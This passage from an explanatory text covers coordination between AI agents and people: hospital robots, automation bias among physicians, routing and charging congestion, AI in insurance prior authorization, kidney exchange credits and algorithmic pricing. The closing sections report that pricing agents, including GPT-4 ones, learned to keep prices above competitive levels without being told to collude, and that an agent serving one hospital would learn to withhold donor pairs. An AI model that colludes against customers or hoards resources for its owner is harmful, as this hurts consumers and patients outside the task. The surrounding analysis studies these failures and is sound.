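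Hospital robots also need to coordinate when they carry medicines, meals and linen through the same building. Each maker's software usually manages only its own robots, so two robots from different makers can meet in a narrow corridor with no common rule for who goes first, or try to use the same lift. Connecting every maker's software separately to every lift and door system also takes a lot of work. Four makers and three building systems would need 12 connections, but only seven if each connected once to a shared framework.

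Open-RMF (Open Robotics Middleware Framework) is an open-source framework of this kind. It grew out of work in Singapore by Open Robotics and the healthcare robotics centre at Changi General Hospital. A program called a fleet adapter translates between each maker's software and the common format. The adapters post their robots' planned routes and times to a shared schedule. If two routes conflict, the adapters propose alternatives and a separate program chooses among the combinations. For a new delivery, the adapters can submit bids based on how soon their robots could do the job or how few resources they would use.

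A robot that takes a lift needs a reservation as well as a route. The framework can request a lift for one robot, send the lift to the right floor and release it once the robot has left. If the robot stalls in the doorway or loses its connection before the release, the lift may stay reserved while other deliveries wait. A time limit on the reservation helps only if the system can also confirm that the robot is out of the lift.

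The amount of control each maker allows over its fleet also limits cooperation. If one fleet accepts new routes and another accepts only commands to pause and resume, the first has to do most of the rerouting. If a fleet reports its positions but takes no commands, the others have to plan around it, as they would around a person pushing a bed.

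## When people rely on agents too much or too little

Most medical agents only give advice, and a partly automated car needs its driver to step in when something goes wrong. In both cases the result depends on how good the agent is and how well a person judges it. Over-reliance means following an agent when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting its help when it is right. Calibrated trust means relying on an agent only as much as is justified by how often it is right in cases like the one at hand.

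People cannot calibrate their trust in an agent from its overall success rate alone. Suppose a diagnostic agent is right in 76 of 80 common cases (95%) and 9 of 20 rare ones (45%), or 85% of cases overall. A physician who expects 85% accuracy in every case will trust the agent too little in the common cases and far too much in the rare ones.

### When a pair beats the better partner

Suppose the physician, working alone, is right in 80 of the same 100 cases but makes different mistakes.

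| | Agent right | Agent wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Physician right** | 70 | 10 |
| **Physician wrong** | 15 | 5 |

In 25 cases, only one of the physician and the agent is right, so the pair's score depends on whose answer the physician chooses. The agent alone gets 85 cases right. The pair gets one more right each time the physician replaces the agent's wrong answer with a right one, and one fewer each time the physician overrides a right answer.

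| What the physician does in the 25 cases | Correct overrides | Wrong overrides | Pair's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the agent | 0 | 0 | 85 |
| Never follows the agent | 10 | 15 | 80 |
| Tosses a coin (average) | 5 | 7.5 | 82.5 |
| Judges fairly well | 8 | 4 | 89 |
| Judges perfectly | 10 | 0 | 95 |

A physician working with an agent is more accurate than the agent alone only if the physician's correct overrides outnumber the wrong ones. A physician who tossed a coin to choose between their own answer and the agent's would do better than the physician alone but worse than the agent alone, so an improvement on the physician's own score doesn't show that pairing them is worthwhile. The physician must also be right in some cases where the agent is wrong. If the agent were right in all 80 cases that the physician got right and in five others, no override could help.

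### What experiments on pairs have found

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences with Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. If that standard deviation is 10 points, a g of −0.23 means the average score is 2.3 points lower.

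On average, pairs of a person and an AI performed worse than the better partner alone (95% confidence interval for the difference, −0.39 to −0.07), but they scored 0.64 higher than people alone. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

The average combines two opposite results. When the person was the stronger partner, pairs did better than that person alone by 0.46, and when the AI was stronger, pairs did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. One set of experiments tested different tasks with the same interface and the same AI accuracy, 73%. People alone spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time. With the AI they reached 69%, four points below the AI alone, because they overrode it wrongly more often than correctly. People alone classified birds correctly 81% of the time, and with the AI they reached 90%, more than either achieved alone.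 Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI, a hypothesis that fits both tasks.

The kind of task mattered too. Pairs lost 0.27 when they had to choose among fixed options and gained 0.19 when they had to create something, such as a text or an image. The gain could be due to chance, because only 34 results involved creation, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

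Most of those experiments predate the wide use of generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative systems, using 1,955 results from 420 papers. Pairs did better than people alone, by 0.53, and worse than the better partner alone, by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 results, because few experiments had tested the AI by itself. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction, while the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. Extraction mistakes are therefore possible, but they are unlikely to have produced the overall pattern, because the results closely match those of the earlier analysis, which used almost entirely different studies.

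Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, object that the typical experiment gave people little chance to learn when they could rely on the AI. They re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. The typical participant handled about 30 cases in one session, without practice and without being told the right answers. Only ten papers included conditions in which participants received this feedback. When people received explanations from the AI but no feedback, human–AI pairs scored 0.31 lower than the better partner alone. When people received both, pairs scored 0.3 higher, although the uncertainty range (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero.

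The objection is reasonable, because people cannot know how much to trust an agent without finding out when it was wrong. But the evidence for it is still limited, because none of the experiments assigned feedback at random, and those that provided it may have differed from the others in other ways. Many physicians would also struggle to get such feedback in practice, since they may never find out whether the agent was right about a patient who recovers at home or sees another doctor.

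### Physicians who receive wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms. The researchers made up the suggestions and presented them as the output of a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives these results:

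| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with a correct suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the misleading cases right. The experiment measures how radiologists respond to an error, not how often one would mislead them in practice, because a clinic would probably stop using a product that was wrong 30% of the time.

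Physicians trained to use AI can still rely on it too much. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI course, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. That half scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a gap of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment.

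The errors affected only half the cases, so if the physicians did equally well on the rest, the adjusted loss on the affected cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss was probably larger for those who read the wrong advice.

The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether wrong advice is worse than none. A simulated study of 223 health professionals suggests that it is. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that incorrect recommendations lowered their accuracy significantly below baseline.

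Physicians can also get too little out of good advice. In a 2024 trial with 50 physicians, those with access to a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. The original researchers suggested that the physicians lacked practice in asking the model questions. If so, some of them never received the good advice, and distrust may not be the only reason they benefited so little.

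Behaviour in a real clinic may differ from behaviour in a test. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomized trial in which a chatbot helped prepare patients' consultations. The researchers tried to tell from physicians' notes which physicians had received the chatbot's help, and did little better than chance. As they argue, this is strong evidence that physicians did not simply copy the AI. But the same result would appear if physicians had ignored the chatbot, so the notes can't be used to distinguish independent judgment from under-reliance.

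### Approving an agent's work afterward

A physician can also let an agent do most of the work and review it later. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a version of Google's AMIE. One agent questions the patient, a second checks each of the first agent's replies and removes any individual medical advice, and a third writes up the case with a proposed diagnosis, a plan and a draft message to the patient. Before the patient gets any diagnosis, a physician reads the write-up alongside the full transcript, edits it, and either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

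The test used actors as patients in 60 scenarios. Early-career physicians and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants did the same job as AMIE under the same rules, and experienced physicians reviewed everyone's work. The final decisions were better when AMIE had prepared the case. Reviewing its cases also took less time than physicians had needed for full consultations in earlier research. But clinicians don't normally withhold all medical advice while taking a history, and Vedadi and colleagues say their study probably underestimates the clinicians.

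The arrangement depends on the reviewer noticing what is wrong or missing. One of AMIE's notes did not mention that the next steps might require hospital care. In 2025, Biro and colleagues tested reviewers by giving primary care physicians AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, some with errors. The physicians sent 35–45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe, according to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service. Some of the edited drafts still contained the error. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that physicians missed two thirds of the faulty messages on average.

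These results are compatible, because a good agent can raise the average quality of decisions even if its reviewers miss many of its errors. But the improvement then comes mostly from the agent, and a hospital should not treat the physician's signature as a reliable safety check.

### What happens to skills

Reviewers can catch errors only while they keep the skill to do the work themselves. The best evidence comes from colonoscopy, where software marks possible polyps on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in a Polish study, physicians detected precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before they began using such software, and in 22.4% of those they did without it afterward. The study compared two periods, so some other change between them may explain the drop.

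Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss. They followed 13 physicians in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after the physicians' use of the software. The table shows how often the physicians found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Physicians | Before | With the software | After |
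|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced group found more polyps with the software. After adjustment for changes in the patients, their later rate of 36.3% was almost no different from their rate in the first phase, so it doesn't show lasting improvement. Three of the group's seven members also performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

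The experienced group gives a better test of skill loss. The fall from 28.4% to 22.4% in the Polish study multiplies the odds of a detection by about 0.73. The confidence interval for the experienced Norwegians runs from 0.76 to 1.12, so their data fit poorly with a loss that large but don't rule out a smaller one. This comparison is rough because the two studies counted different things. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report better later performance among physicians who had trained with the software, but they studied only six physicians. Routine use of AI may erode skills in some settings, but nobody has shown that it generally does.

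### Taking over from an automated car

A driver who supervises a car may have only seconds to notice and correct a mistake. In March 2018, an Uber test car with a safety operator on board struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The operator had been looking at a phone and looked back at the road about one second before impact. An attentive operator would probably have had time to react.

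Even without an emergency, drivers need very different amounts of time to take over from an automated car. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control at 70 mph. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and longer on average if they had been reading. At that speed, a car travels about 60 metres in 1.9 seconds and 800 metres in 25.7 seconds.

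People respond faster when they perceive danger, so the longest time doesn't predict how long drivers would take in an emergency. But it shows why an average is a poor basis for design. If a car gives eight seconds' warning and the typical driver needs five, the slower drivers may still be unprepared. Besides putting a hand on the wheel, the driver has to work out what is happening before steering.

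### One person and many agents

A driver has only one car to watch, but an office supervisor may have several agents. Suppose each agent can work for 20 minutes before someone has to check its output, and each check takes 4 minutes. One supervisor can then keep six agents busy by checking the other five while the first one works. If the supervisor needs another minute at each switch to recall what that agent was doing, the number drops to five.

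Now suppose the company assigns ten agents to the same supervisor. To keep all of them working, the supervisor can spend only about 2.2 minutes on each check, including the time it takes to recall the task. The supervisor can let the agents wait, as remote helpers did with robotaxis during the San Francisco blackout, or check less carefully. A manager who measures output will easily notice waiting agents but can't tell a careless approval from a careful one, and so will tend to push the supervisor toward approving without checking.

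Overreliance can be hard to notice when agents are reliable. If they are right 98% of the time, a supervisor who approves everything is also right 98% of the time. At 200 approval requests a day, the agents would make four errors. A supervisor who missed two thirds of them, as the physicians reviewing drafted messages did, would let through two or three a day and might not hear about them for weeks.

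Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026), in *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, describe three more difficulties. A supervisor who finds an error may not be able to tell which agent introduced it. Several agents can also produce more plausible options than a person can compare. People who only click to approve may lose track of the situation and be slow to react when something goes wrong. All three are plausible, but the paper draws them from other research and adds no measurements of its own. It would be useful to know how many errors a supervisor catches when overseeing two, five or ten agents.

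### Comparing the remedies

Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that displaying the AI's confidence, an obvious remedy for relying on it too much or too little, made no significant difference. A newer trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice was deliberately wrong in three of the cases. Half of the physicians were also told how accurate ChatGPT was on a benchmark. For each recommendation, they saw a traffic light and a numerical rating supplied by three language models from different families.

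Similarly, explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis but were associated with larger gains over people alone in the 2026 one. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 radiologists 20 cases each, with no AI, only a diagnosis from GPT-4, its five most likely diagnoses with short reasons, or a step-by-step explanation.

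Another option is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 70 physicians and a customized GPT-4. One group answered first and could then revise, while the other saw the AI's answer first.

| Remedy | Difference in score | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy figure and traffic light | +7.6 points | The same advice without them |
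| Step-by-step explanation | +7.2 points | A bare diagnosis |
| Five possible diagnoses | −2.5 points | A bare diagnosis |
| Physician answers first | −3.0 points (not significant) | AI answers first |

The traffic light is the most convincing, because the researchers tested it against planted errors. It gives the physician a second opinion on each case and a reason to check some cases more closely. But the trial doesn't show how much of the effect came from the light and how much from the general accuracy figure, and the light would wrongly show green whenever the three rating models shared the error.

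The evidence for the step-by-step explanations is weaker. GPT-4 was more accurate when it reasoned in steps (80% of cases, against 75% when it gave only a diagnosis), which accounts for some of the gain. The explanations still had an advantage when Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for this statistically, but not when they included only the cases in which all versions of the advice were equally right or wrong.

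The list of five diagnoses resembles the way physicians normally reason, but when its first entry was wrong, radiologists chose that entry in 63% to 80% of cases. When they were given only a diagnosis and it was wrong, they followed it in 25% to 31% of cases. Perhaps a list makes radiologists think someone has already considered the alternatives.

Physicians scored 82% when they had to answer before seeing the AI's view, compared with 85% when they saw the AI's view first and 75% with conventional resources. The trial was too small to detect a three-point difference reliably. More importantly, the AI was usually right and the researchers planted no errors in its answers, so following it was a good strategy. Answering independently first should help most when the AI is wrong, which this trial did not test.

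Unexpectedly, when physicians answered first and gave their answers to the AI, it tended to agree with them. In a sample of these cases, the AI's list contained all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI had answered first. Its second opinion was therefore not independent. The obvious fix is to have the AI answer before it receives the physician's view, and to show neither answer until both are complete.

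Selective referral avoids some of these problems by giving each case to only one of the partners. In the invented example with 100 cases, the agent could handle the 80 common ones and get 76 right. If the physician handled the 20 rare ones and got 16 right, the total would be 92, compared with 85 for the agent alone and 80 for the physician alone. Even if half of the rare cases went to the agent by mistake, the expected total would be 88.5. The physician would also have five times as long for each case as when reviewing all 100.

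Direct evidence is scarce, and the closest comes from experiments that gave people and AI different parts of a task. The 2024 analysis found only three such experiments, and their average gain of 0.22 over the better partner could easily be chance. In the 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that dividing the work was associated with better results, both against people alone and against the better partner. They caution that the experiments with divided work may have differed in other ways. A physician who is referred only rare cases also gets less practice with common ones, and may no longer notice when the agent has misclassified a case.

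## Agents that serve different owners

A physician and a diagnostic agent both aim for the right diagnosis, but agents with different owners may have no common aim. A navigation app works for its own driver, an insurer's software for the insurer, and a shop's pricing agent for the shop. Each can serve its owner well and still leave the whole group worse off. Congestion is the simplest case because it can arise without hostility or contact between the agents.

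### Two roads and the price of anarchy

The economist Arthur Pigou described the problem in 1920. Drivers can take either of two roads to a town. The wide road always takes one hour. The narrow road takes x hours, where x is the share of drivers who use it. The narrow road is never slower than the wide one, so every driver takes it and the average trip takes one hour.

A planner would instead choose x to minimize the average time,

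x · x + (1 − x) · 1

which is lowest at x = 1/2. Half of the drivers then need half an hour and the other half need an hour, for an average of 3/4. The price of anarchy is the cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible cost, or 1 ÷ 3/4 = 4/3 in this case. *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* (2019) traces the measure to a 1999 paper by Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou. It also cites a proof that 4/3 is the worst possible ratio on any road network where travel times rise in a straight line with traffic.

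Real delays rise more steeply, and a common engineering formula for road delay uses a fourth power. If the narrow road took x⁴ hours, the ratio would be about 2.15. But real networks also have many routes, and most are less lopsided than Pigou's. *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017) cites an estimate for Singapore in which the upper limit on the ratio is between 1.11 and 1.22.

The ratio also depends on how many people drive. With half as many drivers, all of them could take the narrow road and arrive in half an hour, and no plan would improve on that. With five times as many, every trip would take an hour, and the best plan would lower the average only to 57 minutes. *When is selfish routing bad?* proves that the ratio approaches 1 in very light and very heavy traffic on a broad class of networks, but not on every network. Coordinating routes therefore tends to help most in moderate traffic.

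### Apps that send everyone down the same street

A navigation app can cause longer delays than Pigou's drivers do, because it gives many cars the same advice at once. In an invented example, a main road takes 20 minutes, and a side street takes 12 minutes plus one minute for every ten cars. The app detects an eight-minute saving and sends 200 cars down the side street before its traffic data update. The side street now takes 32 minutes, so the app sends the next drivers back to the main road.

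A better app would predict the effect of its own advice and send 80 cars. Both routes would then take 20 minutes, and the side street would be full of traffic without saving anyone time. Sending 40 cars would save each of those drivers four minutes. But the app would have to keep other drivers on the main road while a 16-minute route was open, and a rival app could attract them by offering that route. None of these calculations includes the noise and danger to residents.

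Navigation apps had been sending drivers through the town of Leonia, New Jersey, on their way to the George Washington Bridge. In January 2018 the town responded by closing about 60 streets to non-residents at rush hour.

Electric cars can cause the same kind of surge. If electricity becomes cheaper at midnight, each owner does best by setting the car to start charging then. A thousand cars that each draw 7 kilowatts would add 7 megawatts of demand within seconds. If each car needed three hours of charging, spreading the charging evenly over six hours would reduce that to 3.5 megawatts. The EV Project, an American study of the early 2010s, recorded such a jump in San Diego, where the cheapest rate began at midnight.

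### Tolls, staggered starts and repeated price signals

A toll makes drivers pay for the delay they cause others. On Pigou's narrow road, a toll worth half an hour would be enough to stop drivers from switching to that road once half of them were on it. Every driver would then lose the equivalent of one hour, either in time or in time plus toll, as before. The whole benefit is the toll money, worth a quarter of an hour per driver on average, so drivers gain only if the city spends it on something they value.

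There is good field evidence that tolls reduce traffic. Stockholm charged drivers to cross into the inner city during a trial in the first half of 2006, and traffic across the boundary fell by about 20%. Much of the traffic returned when the trial ended, which suggests that the charge caused the drop. The city made the charge permanent in 2007. New York began charging in January 2025, and its transit authority counted about 11% fewer vehicles entering the zone in the first year. Both results come from people's decisions. Routing software that counted the toll as a cost might respond more precisely, but neither result tests that.

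Staggering the start times is a simpler approach. Since 2022, British rules have required new home chargers to apply a random delay of up to ten minutes by default when a scheduled charge begins. This protects the grid from a sudden jump in demand but hardly lowers the peak, since cars that charge for three hours will nearly all be charging together after ten minutes. Spreading the load takes delays of hours, and setting them requires information about when each owner needs the car.

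Cars can supply that information through repeated price signals:

1. The electricity company sends each car a forecast price for every hour of the night.
2. Each car replies with the cheapest schedule that will have it ready in time.
3. The company raises the price of crowded hours and lowers the others.
4. The cars revise their plans, and the exchange repeats until the plans stop changing.

The cars must not all revise their plans at once. Suppose 100 cars each need an hour of charging and all plan to start at midnight. If they all respond to the new prices, they will all move to 1 a.m., then all move back. If only ten may move in each round, the split goes from 100–0 to 90–10 and reaches 50–50 after five rounds. Researchers have proved that versions limiting changes in a similar way settle on an even load, but most of the evidence for them comes from mathematics and simulation.

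In a Canadian field experiment by Megan Bailey and colleagues, paying vehicle owners to charge off-peak moved a large share of charging out of the evening, while telling them about the benefits to society had no detectable effect. When the payments stopped, owners went back to their old hours.

### Insurers and hospitals

American insurers often require approval, called prior authorization, before they will pay for a scan, a drug or an operation. Insurers and clinics now both use AI for this process. In *CHI-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that simulates it, a clinic's agent takes a request through eight phases, until it gets an authorization number or runs out of appeals. At the insurer, a nurse compares the request with clinical criteria and can approve it, ask for more information or pass it to a physician. After a denial, the clinic can appeal to an independent reviewer and then to an outside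 organization.

Insurers save money when they refuse to pay for care. PHTI's *Administrative AI* (2026), a report on a workshop of industry and government leaders, gives an estimate that the approval process cuts medical and drug spending by as much as 5%. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) points out that insurers also save by approving obvious cases quickly, so they have incentives both to refuse and to approve. Hospitals want their patients treated and get paid only if the insurer agrees, so they gain from any wording or appeal that gets a request approved.

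PHTI puts the cost of each round of submission and review at $20–30 for the provider and $40–50 for the insurer. An invented example shows how software that makes appeals cheaper can raise total spending. A clinic has a $100 test refused, and an appeal has a one-in-five chance of success. The appeal is worth $20 on average, so the clinic won't spend $25 of staff time on it. If software can write the appeal for $2, the clinic will appeal every time, and the insurer will have to spend about $45 on each review, even though neither side has learned anything new about the patient. The insurer then has a reason to automate as well, after which it can afford to question more requests. Some of the extra appeals will correct real mistakes, but each side would automate even if both would be better off with fewer rounds, like the two robotaxi companies in the prisoner's dilemma.

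Several people at the PHTI workshop said they had already observed such "bot wars", but national data do not show them yet. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) shows that the private plans many older Americans choose in place of traditional Medicare received 1.7 prior authorization requests per member in both 2019 and 2024. This is weak evidence against bot wars because the data end before the newest tools and leave out the messages exchanged about a single request.

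### What the denial data show

Most denials are never appealed, although appeals usually succeed. The figures for nursing facilities come from *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), a review of 19 insurers by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG).

| Requests | Denied | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
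| All services, 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Admission to a skilled nursing facility, June 2024 | 12% | 18% | 95% |

Insurers therefore reversed about 17% of their nursing-facility denials (0.18 × 0.95). The true share of mistaken denials is probably higher, because some patients with a good case never appeal. It is unlikely to be as high as 95%, because patients with the best cases are more likely to appeal. KFF adds that an appeal can also succeed because the clinic supplied a missing document. One contractor, naviHealth, handled half of the nursing-facility requests, and insurers reversed 97% of its appealed denials. In the summary, the inspector general questions the contractors' training and oversight but does not say whether software caused the errors.

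KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) finds that insurers denied at least one in eight standard requests in 2025 across three types of coverage. *Prior authorization denials vary widely among insurers, first-of-its-kind data shows* (Hughes, 2026) reports denial rates ranging from 2% to 25% among insurers. These newer figures cover more of the market than the earlier 7.7%, so they can't be read as a rise from it.

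Learning from such records can also preserve bad decisions. Mello and colleagues warn that a hospital's tool may predict an appeal's chances of success from the insurer's past behaviour. The hospital then files fewer appeals with an insurer that fights every one, whether or not the insurer's denials were right.

Insurers say that their AI never denies care. TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex* quotes Stacie Sutter, who works for a company that manages hospitals' billing and so has an interest in the dispute. She says the claim is technically true, but that the software sorts requests into those that get quick approval and those that a clinician examines. Insurers keep the criteria secret, so hospitals may add detail to every request in the hope of quick approval.

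### Medicare's pilot and the new rules

Traditional Medicare began its own test in January 2026. In a pilot called WISeR, six technology companies use AI to help review requests for selected services in six states. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that, in a comparison with the rest of the country, use of epidural steroid injections fell by 15.0% and use of the other targeted services by 19.5% in the first six months. Hannah Neprash, one of the researchers, says nobody can yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. The pilot introduced prior authorization and AI at the same time, so the drop may have little to do with AI.

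The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for and obtained records showing that Medicare asked at least four of the six companies for information or corrective plans within three months. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports that the requests were about delays, technical failures and poor communication.

A 2024 federal rule, which deals mainly with speed and format, gives many insurers 72 hours to answer urgent prior authorization requests and seven days to answer others. By 1 January 2027, they must also offer a standard connection through which a clinic's software can look up requirements and receive decisions. In a recent survey, only one insurer in ten was completely ready (Heath, 2026, *Few payers are ready for looming electronic prior authorization deadline*). More than 50 insurers also made a voluntary pledge in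 2025 to simplify the process, but some did not sign its update a year later (Sausser and Rayasam, 2026, *Insurers Hedge on Trump-Backed Pledge To Improve Denials Process*).

A shared format helps when a document is missing, but much less when the two sides disagree about what care is necessary. Optum Rx and Cleveland Clinic reported that, by their own figures, a pilot of faster approvals cut denials for missing information by 68%. PHTI notes that four large insurers together require approval for more than 5,000 procedure codes, and all four agree on only 3% of them.

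Other rules concern who makes the decision. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) explains that Medicare Advantage insurers may not decide whether care is medically necessary using software that ignores the patient's circumstances, and that a health professional must review any denial on those grounds. Illinois has a similar rule, and Texas lets its insurance commissioner inspect the software. State laws generally don't apply to employers that pay their workers' medical costs themselves, and these employers cover most Americans who get insurance through work. Human review also provides less protection than it seems to, because physicians often approve faulty AI drafts.

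Hospitals and insurers also use AI against each other in billing disputes. The Daily Record's *Insurers and hospitals turn to new AI for age-old battle over charges* (2026) cites a Blue Cross Blue Shield analysis that links about $663 million of inpatient spending and at least $1.67 billion of outpatient spending to more aggressive AI-assisted coding by hospitals. The estimate comes from the insurers' side, and better records can legitimately raise a bill. PHTI reports that some insurers have responded with across-the-board payment cuts. These cuts also affect hospitals that bill accurately, giving them more reason to code aggressively.

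Blocking one way of gaming payment rules may only encourage another. *Healthcare Mechanisms from Policy-as-Code Search under Strategic Provider Response* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated hospital that could raise its income by exaggerating patients' conditions or by favouring easy patients. When audits stopped the exaggeration, the selection of easy patients more than doubled. A language model then searched for better payment rules and found a set that eliminated exaggerated billing and halved the rejection of patients. Real hospitals can respond in more ways than the simulated one, so the result is stronger evidence for testing rules for side effects than for adopting any particular rule.

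### Credits for sharing kidney donors

Kidney exchange shows how a rule can change what an owner gains. Some patients have a willing donor whose kidney their body would reject. Two such patients can swap donors if each donor's kidney suits the other patient, and a national program can find more swaps than one hospital can. Matching software can find the largest set of swaps, but only among the patient-donor pairs that hospitals register.

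Suppose hospital A has two easily matched pairs, A1 and A2, that could swap with each other. Hospital B has two hard-to-match pairs, B1 and B2. B1 could swap only with A1, and B2 only with A2. If both hospitals register all their pairs, all four patients get a kidney. If A arranges its own swap, only its two patients get one. A gets two transplants either way, so it gains nothing by registering its pairs. If B2 isn't available, A can lose by registering, because the program may match A1 with B1 and leave A2's patient waiting. An agent whose goal is to maximize hospital A's transplants would learn to withhold the hospital's easily matched pairs.

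A credit system rewards hospitals for the transplants their pairs make possible. When many hard-to-match pairs are waiting, one more easy pair makes about two transplants possible, while one more hard pair usually just joins the queue. If a hospital earns two credits for registering an easy pair and spends one on each transplant, hospital A earns four credits by registering A1 and A2 and spends two. It can use the other two to get priority for its own hard-to-match patients later. If it withheld the pairs, it would lose those two future transplants.

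Chen Hajaj and colleagues proved in 2015 that a credit mechanism can make full disclosure each hospital's best strategy and still produce the largest number of matches. The mechanism relies on hospitals caring about later rounds, because credits are useless to a hospital that is about to leave. Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues estimated in 2019 that fixing the American market's failures could raise the number of exchange transplants by 30% to 63%. They found that hospitals still arranged most exchanges themselves. Their estimate assumes changes in who pays for the work, so credits alone might achieve less.

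### How pricing algorithms can learn to collude

Owners can also do too well together, at their customers' expense. Q-learning, the method in the best-known pricing experiments, keeps a table of estimates. Each entry gives the profit to expect, now and later, from charging a certain price after a certain pair of prices in the last round. After every round, the program updates the entry it used:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit now + δ × best estimate for the next round)

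Here α sets how fast the program learns and δ sets how much weight it gives later profits. Suppose two shops each earn 10 a round at a high price. A shop that undercuts its rival earns 15 once, but if the rival then charges a low price for three rounds, both earn 5 a round. Undercutting therefore earns 30 over four rounds, compared with 40 for keeping the price high, so the program's estimate of the value of undercutting falls. Two programs can learn to keep prices high under the threat of such retaliation without exchanging messages or being programmed to do so.

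Emilio Calvano and colleagues found in 2020 that pricing programs kept prices high in simulated markets. The programs typically earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit that a monopoly would have brought. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price in response, and both gradually returned to high prices.

These programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn. At one price change an hour, 500,000 rounds would take 57 years, though a firm could train its program in a simulator first. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) also lists the objection that competitors may be able to exploit such simple learners. Ibrahim Abada and colleagues have argued that some of the high prices are a mistake, made when programs stop exploring before they discover that a lower price would earn more. Customers pay too much whether a mistake or a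 threat keeps prices high, but better software would remove the mistake, while it might make the threat stronger.

Language models don't need the long training, because they can set prices from written instructions. In 2024 Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices in a simulated market for 300 rounds. The agents kept prices above the competitive level although no instruction mentioned collusion, and a small change in the wording of the instructions greatly affected how high the prices were. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) reuses the set-up with GPT-4o and labels the two versions of the instructions "collusive" and "competitive". A shop owner could easily write instructions like the "collusive" ones without intending harm.

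The agents in most such tests are identical or nearly so. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) examines whether collusion would survive among the varied agents of a real market, partly by looking at patience. As in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperation is worthwhile only if agents value future profits enough. If undercutting leads to permanently low prices, the two shops each need a δ of at least 0.5 to keep prices high. An agent with a δ of 0.4 will undercut, however patient its rival is. More competitors also make collusion harder. In the simplest textbook market, where firms sell identical goods, the required δ rises from 0.5 with two firms to 0.8 with five.

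The German petrol-station margins are still among the best field evidence of collusion by independent agents, but they are indirect. Such agents have been shown to collude in simulated markets, and nobody knows how common this is in real ones.

### What competition law covers

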